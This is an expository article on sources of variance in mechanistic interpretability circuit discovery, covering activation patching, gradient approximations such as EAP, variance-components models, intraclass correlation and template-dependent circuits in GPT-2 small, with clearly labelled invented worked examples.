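# Sources of variance in mechanistic interpretability results: inputs, approximation error and choice of method

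## What does circuit discovery measure, and at which steps can its result vary?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of their work on language models is circuit discovery. They pick a behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form, and look for a small set of internal connections, called a circuit, that carries it out. In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the choice of a name at the end of a sentence to 26 components of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers have since automated most of the search.

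Circuit discovery is a measuring procedure, and it may return a different set of connections when it uses different prompts, a faster way of scoring the connections, or a different cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. It defines a quantity over a population of prompts, estimates that quantity from a sample, and uses a rule to turn the estimate into a circuit. The notation below follows that paper.

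### A model as a graph

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. A fixed formula converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

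Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later component takes that sum as its input. Each term in the sum can therefore be singled out. The term that a head in layer 5 contributes to the input of the MLP in layer 9 is the edge from that head to that MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The number is so high partly because each component has an edge to every later component, and partly because each head has separate edges for its three inputs, the query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it takes from them.

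A circuit here is a subset of the graph's edges that links the input to the logits. Researchers choose which graph to use. Wang and colleagues worked with heads at particular token positions and did not study the MLPs, while much of the later work uses edges between whole heads and MLPs. Researchers cannot compare a list of heads with a list of edges item by item, even when both concern the same behaviour in the same model.

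### One prompt pair through activation patching

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measure how strongly the model favors "Mary" over "John" by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

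Activation patching needs a second, corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Nothing in the sentence now distinguishes Mary from John as the recipient, and the logit difference falls to around zero. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the two runs differ in the repeated name and whatever the model computes from it.

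The procedure for one edge then has three runs. The logit differences here are invented.

1. In the clean run the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher records a logit difference of 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every component. The logit difference is 0.
3. In the patched run the model processes the clean prompt again, except that at one edge, from component u to component v, the researcher swaps in the stored output of u from the corrupted run. Only v receives the swapped term. All other components receive the output of u as usual, and the model computes everything after v afresh. The logit difference is now 2.5.

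Patching this edge lowers the model's logit difference by 1.0, which is the edge's exact score on this prompt pair. Computing exact scores for all edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs takes more than 32 million patched runs, so many studies estimate the drop from gradients instead. Methods for doing this include edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), and its successor, EAP-IG.

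Patching can also go in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put a clean activation into the corrupted run and measure how much of the behaviour returns. They divide the recovery by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and call putting corrupted activations into a clean run noising. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both deliver a clean signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C needs a clean signal from only one of them, denoising finds both and noising misses them.

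Real models have such redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that supply the name only when the researcher disables the heads that normally do so. In earlier work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss. A noising score therefore measures the effect of disturbing one edge while the rest of the model can compensate, and this effect may be much smaller than the edge's contribution to the normal computation.

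Published descriptions of a method are not always reliable about which direction it uses. A footnote in the paper by Méloux and colleagues describes EAP, EAP-IG and the older algorithm ACDC as commonly measuring restoration. The original papers instead define the effect of an edge by inserting its corrupted activation into a clean run, the same direction as in the three runs above. Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues both use this definition, as does *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC.

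### From a score to a circuit

The general theory behind patching is causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for finding how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable, the mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey interpretability research in these terms. Here the cause is the prompt, the outcome is some measure of the model's output, and the mediator is an edge. Let x be the clean prompt and x_corr the corrupted one. Let M_e(x) be the value that edge e takes on prompt x, and Y(x, m) the output measure when the model processes x with that edge held at the value m. The score is

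S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

that is, the patched run minus the clean run. Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect: indirect because it passes through the mediator, natural because the mediator takes a value that it really has on some input, where other kinds of patching set it to zero or add noise.

If Y is the logit difference, an edge that supports the behaviour gets a negative score, because patching it lowers Y. Mueller and colleagues reverse the subtraction. Hanna and colleagues keep the order but multiply Y by −1 to turn it into a loss. The examples here use Hanna and colleagues' convention, so the drop of 1.0 in the logit difference in the patched run gives S = 1.0.

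For a fixed model and a fixed prompt pair, S involves no chance at all. Anyone who repeats the three runs gets the same number, up to rounding in the hardware. Chance comes in with the choice of pair. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, fixed wordings into which a program inserts random names, places and objects, and the edge from u to v may matter more in one sentence than in another. The quantity of interest is therefore the mean score over a population D of prompt pairs,

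μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)], with (x, x_corr) drawn from D.

This is the estimand, the thing that the study sets out to estimate. Nobody can run the whole population, so one takes n pairs and averages:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, x_i, x_corr,i).

Papers often don't state the prompt distribution D, and a phrase like "the IOI circuit" suggests that the result covers more than the sentences produced by one generator. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that patching results hold for the prompt distribution that produced them and support no claim about the model's behaviour outside that distribution.

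Averaging can also cancel out effects of opposite sign. An edge that helps by 1.0 on half of the prompts and hurts by 1.0 on the other half has a mean score of zero, although it matters on every prompt. Syed and colleagues define the effect of an edge as an absolute value, which would give the same edge a mean of 1.0. These are different estimands, and it could be reasonable to estimate either.

The last step is the selection rule, which turns averaged scores into a circuit, C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ), where A is the rule and Λ is its settings. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the k largest. Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search, which in their experience gives circuits that reproduce the model better, and then prune every component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. In one of their runs on verb agreement, pruning removed all 200 selected edges.

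ACDC scores and selects edges in the same step. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. If removing an edge shifts the output probabilities by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out; otherwise, ACDC restores it. ACDC therefore tests edges in a graph from which it has already removed others, and Conmy and colleagues note one case in which the order of testing affected the result.

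### Three standard tasks and four measures

Besides IOI, two tasks recur in this literature. In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the model receives a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb like "are". The corrupted prompt replaces "keys" with "key". *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 41 is valid. The corrupted prompt changes the first year to 1701, so the first year no longer rules out low endings. The output measure for this task is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

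A small model can do all three tasks, the prompts come in matched pairs, and there is little dispute about which answers are right. The output measures are less uniform than the prompts. For SVA, Hanna and colleagues use a difference in probabilities and Méloux and colleagues use a difference in logits, so their scores for the same edge are on different scales.

Four measures describe how far results vary or how well a circuit performs. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. For example, suppose an invented edge's exact score has mean 1.0 and variance 0.25 over the population. Its standard deviation and CV are then both 0.5. The CV has no unit, so it can be used to compare edges on different scales, but it grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. A high CV therefore means very little for most edges in a model, since they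 have almost no effect on any given task.

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67, even though 80% of each circuit's edges are shared. A difference in size also lowers the index, so a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

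Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the researcher runs the clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit patched. Hanna and colleagues calculate it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's average on the original output measure (where higher is better), and b and b′ are the full model's averages on clean and corrupted prompts, respectively. With b = 3.5, b′ = 0 and m = 2.8, faithfulness is 0.8. The score can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely (Wang and colleagues found two such heads for IOI), and a circuit without them may score higher than the full model. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) object in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that "faithfulness" has been used for two purposes, finding the parts that help performance and finding all parts with any effect. They propose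 a separate measure for each.

Circuit error is a cruder measure, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. A circuit that halved the logit difference on every prompt would have a faithfulness of 0.5, but it could still give the same answer as the model every time and so have a circuit error of zero. A circuit can also match the model's average logit difference while failing on some prompts and overshooting on others.

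### Where the variation enters

Laid out in order, the procedure has five steps, and each is open to variation of a particular kind.

| Step | What the researcher does | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Draws n clean prompts from a population | Input variance: the exact score differs between pairs, so the average depends on the draw |
| Corruption and output measure | Decides what the corrupted state is and how to read the output | Methodological sensitivity |
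| Scoring | Patches each edge, or estimates the effect from gradients | Approximation error, if the scores are estimates |
| Averaging | Takes the mean, or another summary such as the median | Methodological sensitivity |
| Selection | Applies a rule with a size or a threshold | Methodological sensitivity; small shifts in the scores also become edges gained or lost |

Input variance exists even without approximation. In the invented edge, it is 0.25, with 0.16 between templates and 0.09 within them. A larger sample does not reduce this variance, but it brings the average closer to μ_e.

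Approximation error is the difference between the approximate and exact scores on the same pair. Suppose the hypothetical edge's approximate score has mean 0.3 and variance 0.13, while its exact score has mean 1.0. Adding more prompts will bring the average approximate score closer to 0.3, but it won't remove the 0.7 difference between the two means.

Methodological sensitivity is a more mixed category because only some choices change the estimand. Mueller and colleagues remark in the benchmark paper that the corrupted input to a large extent defines the task. If it swaps in a random name, the model's task becomes distinguishing the indirect object from a random name rather than producing the indirect object. Two researchers who corrupt their prompts differently may therefore get different values of μ_e and both be right. Raising k from 100 to 200, by contrast, doesn't change the estimand,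 since it lengthens the list without changing any score.

The choice of gradient method is both a decision by the researcher and a source of error. Researchers can measure that error by comparing the approximate scores with exact scores on the same pairs. If they only compare two approximations with each other, they can see that the choice of method affects the result, but not which method is more accurate.

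A published circuit usually comes from one pass through all five steps, and it shows only which edges were selected, not their scores. An edge that scored far above the cut-off looks the same as one that barely passed, and an edge that fell just below it does not appear. If two groups publish IOI circuits for GPT-2 small that have half of their edges in common, the cause may be different sentences, a different approximation or a different k, and the reader cannot tell which from the two lists. High faithfulness does not settle the matter either, because it is a measure of the circuit that was found, not of whether a second sample of prompts would have led to the same one.

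The research process adds to the difficulty. Conmy and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers choose a behaviour and a dataset, define the graph, patch, and then repeat these steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. The published circuit may therefore be one of several they saw. Hanna and colleagues would like researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits, which would at least show which edges are close to the cut-off. But only a measure of spread would show how much those scores would change with a new sample.

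## How can the total variation be split into sources?

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It is more useful here than the standard deviation because the variances of independent quantities can be added. If two independent quantities have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their variances are 9 and 16, so their sum has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Variances may not add if the quantities are dependent, and the error in an approximate score may well depend on the exact score, since the approximate score is meant to follow it.

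### Variation between and within templates

Take the invented edge again, whose exact score S has a variance of 0.25. Every prompt pair belongs to some template T, and the law of total variance states that

Var(S) = Var(E[S | T]) + E[Var(S | T)].

E[S | T] is the mean score within one template, so Var(E[S | T]) is the variance of the template means. E[Var(S | T)] is the variance inside a template, averaged over templates. For this edge the law gives 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. These figures would arise if, for example, half of the templates had a mean score of 0.6, the other half had a mean of 1.4, and the scores within each template had a standard deviation of 0.3.

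The proof starts by writing the difference between a score and the overall mean as the sum of two differences, one between the score and its template mean and one between the template mean and the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the differences between scores and their template mean average to zero within each template. The law therefore holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

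A researcher could also group the same prompts by the names in them, or by which name comes first. The total stays at 0.25, but the two parts change. Shares from different groupings can overlap. If a generator uses some names only in some templates, some of the variation counts both as variation between templates and as variation between names, so the two shares may add up to more than the total.

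### The variance of scores and the variance of their mean

The figure of 0.25 describes single scores, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The average of n scores has a variance of its own, which describes how much that average would change with a new sample. If the n pairs are independent draws from the population,

Var(Ŝ) = Var(S) / n.

With 100 pairs, the variance of the mean is 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.05. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 0.025. A researcher can therefore know an edge's mean effect almost exactly even when the effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

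Prompts from a generator are often not independent draws from the population that the researcher cares about. Suppose that population contains many templates, and the researcher has written 15 of them and filled each with 100 sets of names and objects. Two prompts from the same template have the template's effect in common, so their scores have a covariance of 0.16. The variance of the average is then

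0.16 / 15 + 0.09 / 1,500 = 0.0107,

and the standard error is 0.10. Dividing 0.25 by 1,500 would have given a standard error of 0.013, which is eight times too small. Generating 1,000 prompts from each template instead of 100 would hardly help, because only more templates reduce the larger term. With 60 templates and 25 prompts from each, the total is still 1,500 prompts but the standard error falls to 0.05.

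### The exact score plus an error

Let G be the approximate score on a prompt pair and ε the approximation error, so that G = S + ε. Writing each quantity as a distance from its own mean and squaring gives

Var(G) = Var(S) + Var(ε) + 2 Cov(S, ε).

The covariance is positive if the error tends to be above average on inputs where the exact score is high, and negative if the error tends to be below average there. The input variance and the error variance add up to the variance of the approximate score only when the covariance is zero.

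In the running example, Var(S) is 0.25 and Var(G) is 0.13. If the error were uncorrelated with the exact score, Var(G) would be at least 0.25, so their covariance must be negative. The two variances do not determine its size. The identity holds with Var(ε) = 0.08 and a covariance of −0.10, since 0.25 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.13, but it also holds with Var(ε) = 0.23 and a covariance of −0.175. The correlation between the approximate and exact scores is 0.83 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, so the approximation could be either fairly good or rather poor at telling inputs apart. Any value of Var(ε) between about 0.02 and 0.74 fits the same two variances. To find the right value, a researcher needs both scores on the same prompt pairs.

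Percentages make little sense here. With Var(ε) = 0.08, the input variance is 192% of the variance of the approximate score, the error variance is 62%, and the covariance term is −154%. Any rule for dividing the covariance between the other two terms would be arbitrary.

Var(G) always equals the part that a straight-line prediction from the exact score can explain plus the part that it cannot. When Var(ε) = 0.08, these parts are 0.09 and 0.04, so 69% of the variance in the approximate score follows the exact score. When Var(ε) = 0.23, the share is only 17%. This split describes how well the approximation tracks the exact score, but it doesn't separate the variation present before approximation from the variation that approximation added.

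Statisticians have studied special cases of the identity as measurement error. In the classical model, the error averages zero at every value of the true quantity, E[ε | S] = 0, a condition that *Generalized measurement error* traces to Pearson and Spearman. This condition rules out both a mean error and a covariance, so the measurements always vary more than the truth. With Berkson error, the truth varies more than the measurements. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* gives the example of a researcher who assigns one estimated exposure to a whole group of workers, whose true exposures scatter around that value. The invented edge cannot have classical error. After a correction for the difference in means, it could have Berkson error, with Var(ε) = 0.12 and a covariance of −0.12. But the way gradient methods work doesn't guarantee that their errors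 fit either model.

Méloux and colleagues compared exact scores with EAP scores and found that EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation but a higher CV. They interpret the higher CV as noise on top of the natural variation. The invented edge has the same pattern, with a CV of 0.5 for the exact score and 1.2 for the approximate one, but its CV rises because the mean shrinks proportionally more than the standard deviation does. For an edge like this, the approximate score varies less than the exact score, so its variance cannot be natural variation plus independent noise. Méloux and colleagues leave the split into estimator variance and intrinsic variance to future work.

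### Why more prompts do not remove bias

The invented edge's mean error of −0.7 is the bias of the approximation as an estimate of μ_e. The expected squared distance between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate is the squared bias plus the variance. For an average of n independent approximate scores, that is

(−0.7)² + 0.13 / n = 0.49 + 0.13 / n.

The result stays above 0.49 however large n becomes. For a single exact score it is 0.25, so by this criterion one exact score is a better estimate for this edge than the average of any number of approximate scores.

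A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on datasets drawn with replacement from the original one, doesn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 prompts, the bootstrap averages would cluster around 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.011. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, make the same point about clinical measurements. If the measuring procedures have fixed biases, the average reading differs systematically from the population average, and adding patients will not correct the difference.

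Bias can change a circuit when it differs from edge to edge. If every approximate mean were 0.3 times the exact mean, the ranking of the edges would stay the same, and so would a list of the k highest. But suppose one edge has an exact mean of 1.0 and an approximate mean of 0.3, while another has an exact mean of 0.6 and an approximate mean of 0.5. The approximation then ranks the second edge above the first, and a larger sample makes this wrong order more certain.

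### A model with several factors

A study that compares several estimators and several perturbations needs more terms than S and ε. Let x_ijk be the score of one edge on input i, with estimator j (exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG) and perturbation k (a swapped name, for example, or the component's average activation). A variance-components model writes this score as

x_ijk = μ + a_i + b_j + c_k + (ab)_ij + (ac)_ik + (bc)_jk + r_ijk.

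Here μ is the overall mean, and a_i is the amount by which input i raises or lowers the score, averaged over estimators and perturbations. The terms b_j and c_k do the same for the estimator and the perturbation. An interaction such as (ab)_ij is the part of the score for a combination of input and estimator that their separate effects don't account for. The residual r_ijk is the remainder. The formula extends the one that Liljequist and colleagues discuss for repeated measurements on a group of subjects, which has terms for the subject, the systematic shift of each measurement, their interaction and the error.

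In medicine the residual contains noise, since a second blood pressure reading on the same patient will usually differ from the first. Repeating a patching run gives the same score, so r_ijk is just the three-way interaction between input, estimator and perturbation. But if the perturbation has a random element, such as noise added to the model's representation of the prompt, each new draw gives a new score, and r_ijk contains noise too. To separate that noise from the three-way interaction, the researcher has to repeat the draw for the same input and estimator.

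Approximation error appears in two terms of this model. With the perturbation held constant, the mean error of −0.7 is a difference between estimator effects, b_j, and the variation in error across inputs is part of the interaction between input and estimator. A study that omits the interaction therefore omits most of what people mean by approximation noise.

If all the terms are random and independent of each other, the variance of x_ijk is the sum of seven variance components, one for each term after μ. Independence is a strong assumption. The standard model gives every estimator the same variance across inputs, because that variance is always the sum of the same components, for a_i and for the interactions. But the invented edge has a variance of 0.25 under exact patching and 0.13 under the approximation. A standard model fitted to both sets of scores would give the two estimators a single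 compromise variance, so the identity with the covariance term is more suitable here.

### Random and fixed factors

A factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, as with inputs. It is fixed if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. Estimators are usually fixed, because researchers choose specific methods such as EAP and EAP-IG rather than sampling them from a population of possible gradient methods.

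The same factor can be random in one study and fixed in another, depending on the estimand. If the 15 templates in the earlier example are a sample of the ways people write such sentences, the standard error is 0.10. But if the researcher only wants the mean over those 15 templates, and has 100 prompts from each, variation between the template means no longer adds uncertainty. The variance of the average is then 0.09/1,500, and the standard error is below 0.01.

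A fixed factor has no population variance to estimate. One can still compute the spread of the chosen levels, as Liljequist and colleagues do for fixed biases, by adding up the squared distances from their average and dividing by the number of levels minus one. For two invented estimators with means of 1.0 and 0.3, this gives 0.245, so the choice of estimator appears to matter about as much as the inputs, whose variance is 0.25. Adding a third invented estimator with a mean of 0.9 lowers the spread to 0.143, although neither the inputs nor the original two estimators have changed. A percentage share for "choice of method" therefore always depends on which methods the researcher compared.

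Treating a factor with few levels as random does not solve this. If the level effects are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from two levels runs from about 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate. With five levels, it still runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

### Crossed and nested designs

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. For example, *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* considers reliability studies in which the same raters assess every subject. The equivalent here is a study that computes both the exact and the approximate score on every prompt pair. This design makes Var(ε) and Cov(S, ε) measurable.

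A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Prompts are nested in templates, since each prompt belongs to only one template. Names could be crossed with templates if the generator puts the same set of names into every template, which would let the researcher separate the effect of the names from the effect of the wording.

Nesting is a problem when it involves the comparison of interest. Suppose one team runs EAP on 500 prompts and another runs exact patching on 500 different prompts. If both samples come from the same population, the difference between their averages is a fair estimate of the mean error. But no prompt has both scores, so nobody can calculate the covariance. If the teams also used different templates, even the mean error is uncertain, because part of the difference may come from the templates.

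Many real designs are partly crossed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) fitted a variance-components model to scores for explanations of sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One language model then writes an explanation of each feature, and another scores it. Their formula has separate random terms for the feature, the text corpus, the draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation (the explainer), and the type of autoencoder. They varied these factors mostly one at a time, so they call the resulting estimates approximate. The formula has no interaction or residual terms, so it has no separate term for, say, an effect that occurs only with a particular combination of corpus and explainer. It also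 treats the two explainers and three types of autoencoder as random samples.

### Estimating the components with mean squares and REML

Suppose a researcher has 15 templates with 10 prompts each and wants to estimate the variance between templates, 0.16, and the variance within them, 0.09. The variance of the 15 template averages would overstate the variance between templates. Each average rests on only 10 prompts, so their variance has an expected value of 0.16 + 0.09/10 = 0.169. Analysis of variance corrects for this. The expected mean square is 0.09 within templates and 10 × 0.16 + 0.09 = 1.69 between templates. Subtracting 0.09 from 1.69 and dividing by 10 gives 0.16.

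This works well when every template has the same number of prompts. For uneven or partly crossed data, researchers usually use restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They tend to underestimate variances because they measure the spread around a mean calculated from the same data. With two scores, 0.8 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. REML first replaces the scores with differences that don't depend on the mean, in this case the single difference 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score, so the REML estimate is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, the same result as the usual variance formula that divides by n − 1 instead of n.

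REML does the same thing with several factors. It removes the overall mean and any fixed effects from the data, then searches for the variance components that make the remaining differences most probable. If two factors always change together in the data, REML can't separate their contributions, because many combinations of components fit equally well. Most software also keeps the estimates from falling below zero, so an estimate of exactly zero can mean that there were too few data to detect the component.

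### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses one variance component as a share of the total. It is the variance between the objects of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. If templates are the objects, the ICC of the invented edge is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen prompts from the same template.

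Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a systematic shift between measuring conditions. Suppose the objects are edges whose mean scores have a variance of 0.8, each estimator shifts all edge scores by a common amount that has a variance of 0.8 across estimators, and the remaining variance is 0.2. The ICC for absolute agreement counts the shift as error and is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The ICC for consistency leaves the shift out and is 0.8/1.0 = 0.80. Consistency is enough when a rule keeps the k highest scores, because a common shift doesn't change the order, but a fixed threshold requires absolute agreement.

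The older one-way ICC has no term for such shifts. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing all three versions. If they are nearly equal, there is probably no systematic shift and the one-way version is valid. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the one-way version is misleading and one should report the other two. The names of the versions are less consistent across papers than the formulas. Van der Ben and colleagues describe ICC(2,1) as a mixed model with fixed conditions, while *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists it as a model with random conditions. According to Liljequist and colleagues, the formula for absolute agreement is the same in both models, so the difference in labels doesn't affect the ICC value.

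An estimated ICC can be negative, even though a share of variance cannot. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative one-way ICC simply a bad estimate, which can occur by chance in a small sample. Their algebra implies that systematic shifts between conditions can also cause it. With k conditions, the numerator of the one-way formula then estimates the variance between objects minus 1/k of the variance of the shifts. If the shifts are large enough, this difference is negative however many objects the study includes.

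The ICC also depends on which objects the researcher includes. With an unwanted variance of 0.09, the ICC is 0.64 when the variance between objects is 0.16 but 0.10 when it is 0.01, even though the measurements are equally precise. A researcher could raise a scoring method's ICC just by adding some edges with very large effects to the comparison.

### Why a circuit has no variance components

Everything so far applies to numbers, but a circuit is a set of edges, so its variance is not directly defined. A circuit can, however, be coded as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each edge it contains. If an edge enters the circuit with probability p, its entry has variance p(1 − p). Twice the sum of these variances over all edges is the expected number of edges on which two independent runs disagree, and the law of total variance applies to that count.

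These parts have no fixed relation to the variance components of the scores. An edge enters the circuit if its score is above a cut-off, so the effect of a given amount of variation depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. With 100 independent prompts, the invented edge has a mean exact score of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.05. If the cut-off is 0.5, the edge enters the circuit almost every time, and would still do so if the input variance doubled. If the cut-off is 1.0, the edge enters in about half of all samples, even with 10,000 prompts. Causes can also interact in their effect on the circuit when their effects on the score simply add. Suppose an edge's score is 0.15 above the cut-off, a new sample lowers it by 0.10, and a change of estimator lowers it by another 0.10. Neither change alone removes the edge from the circuit, but the two together do.

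The Jaccard index is also hard to split into sources because its denominator changes with the overlap. If a new sample replaces two edges in a circuit of 10, the index is 8/12, or 0.67, which is a loss of 0.33. A change of estimator that replaces two other edges gives the same loss. If both changes together replace all four edges, the index is 6/14, or 0.43, and the loss is 0.57 rather than the sum, 0.67. If the new sample and the new estimator each replace the same two edges with the same two new ones, the joint loss could be just 0.33. A list with one Jaccard index for each source of variation therefore does not divide the total instability into parts, and its numbers cannot be turned into percentages.

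Even comparing two Jaccard values requires some care because, as Van der Ben and colleagues point out, the value expected by chance depends on the size of the pool. For two random selections of k items out of N, it is about k/(2N − k). With k = 10, that is 0.05 for a pool of 100 and 0.02 for a pool of 250. They divide the observed index by this chance value and call the ratio the lift. For two circuits of 200 edges each, out of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, the chance value is 0.003. An index of 0.3 is then about a hundred times the chance value, although the two circuits still differ in more than half of their edges.

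## How much does a component's effect vary from input to input?

Measuring how much an edge's effect varies, without approximation error, requires patching the edge on many prompt pairs and keeping the individual scores. Méloux and colleagues did this for every edge of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was often close to half its mean, a CV of about 0.5, the same as for the invented edge. They write in the main text that the computation required restricted this experiment to IOI, but their captions and limitations name both IOI and Greater-Than, and the paper has a plot for each. They have no exact scores for the larger Llama models in the study, so the 0.5 figure applies to one small model on two simple tasks.

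Patching a given pair always gives the same score, so the spread reflects real differences between pairs in how much the model depends on the edge, not measurement noise. A researcher may be able to predict the score from features of the prompt.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of a component is a volatile random variable and not a fixed property. A coefficient of variation of 0.5 also allows a milder reading. If the scores are normally distributed, the edge's effect has the opposite sign from its average on only about 2% of inputs. The pattern of the variation matters more than its size. If the edge has a somewhat larger effect on prompts where the model's preference is stronger, one average describes all prompts fairly well, but if it has a large effect in one kind of sentence and none in another, the average describes neither kind.

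Some of the spread may come from the corrupted prompt. Each score is computed from a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and in IOI the corrupted prompt contains a randomly chosen third name. Scoring each clean prompt against several corrupted prompts that differ only in that name would show how much the choice of name contributes.

### Circuits for single prompts

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the source of the variation by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts in several templates, scored all edges on each prompt with CEAP, their own gradient method, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. For SVA in GPT-2 small, they chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness (the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1) fell below 0.2.

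The SVA templates formed two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The same split appeared when Wu and colleagues compared the edge rankings for each prompt instead of the circuits, so the split isn't a product of the cut-off.

CEAP scores are approximate, so some of the difference between templates could come from differences in approximation error. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers tested the circuits by actually patching the other edges. In one example they also exchanged the circuits of two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the "teachers" prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. This difference was 0.07 with the prompt's own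 circuit and −0.22 with the "senators" circuit, which means the wrong forms became more probable. The exchange had a much smaller effect on the "senators" prompt, where the difference was 0.35 in the full model, 0.34 with its own circuit and 0.26 with the "teachers" circuit. One circuit can therefore partly substitute for another even when they share few edges.

The position of the noun that changes in the corrupted prompt may help to explain the groups. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word. The clean and corrupted runs are identical at every earlier position, so no attention head has to bring the noun's number forward. In the "senators" prompt, six words follow the noun, and some head must carry its number to the end. Several SVA templates are of each type. This explanation is a conjecture, and Wu and colleagues write that there is no principled way yet to determine which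 templates share a circuit.

They also report template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and for a second model, Pythia-160M, but the results for these two tasks are less clear-cut. For IOI in GPT-2 small, average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, so those circuits are a weaker basis for comparison. The Greater-Than templates share the same wording and differ in the tens digit of the starting year. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 form a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters.

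### Which differences between prompts matter?

The dependence on templates also appears with a method that uses neither gradients of the output nor corrupted prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run of the model. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head, it looks for the smallest set of earlier outputs whose removal would stop the head from attending to the token it did, then repeats the search for the heads that produced those outputs. Each edge is labeled with the direction in the residual stream that carries the information, which the paper calls a signal.

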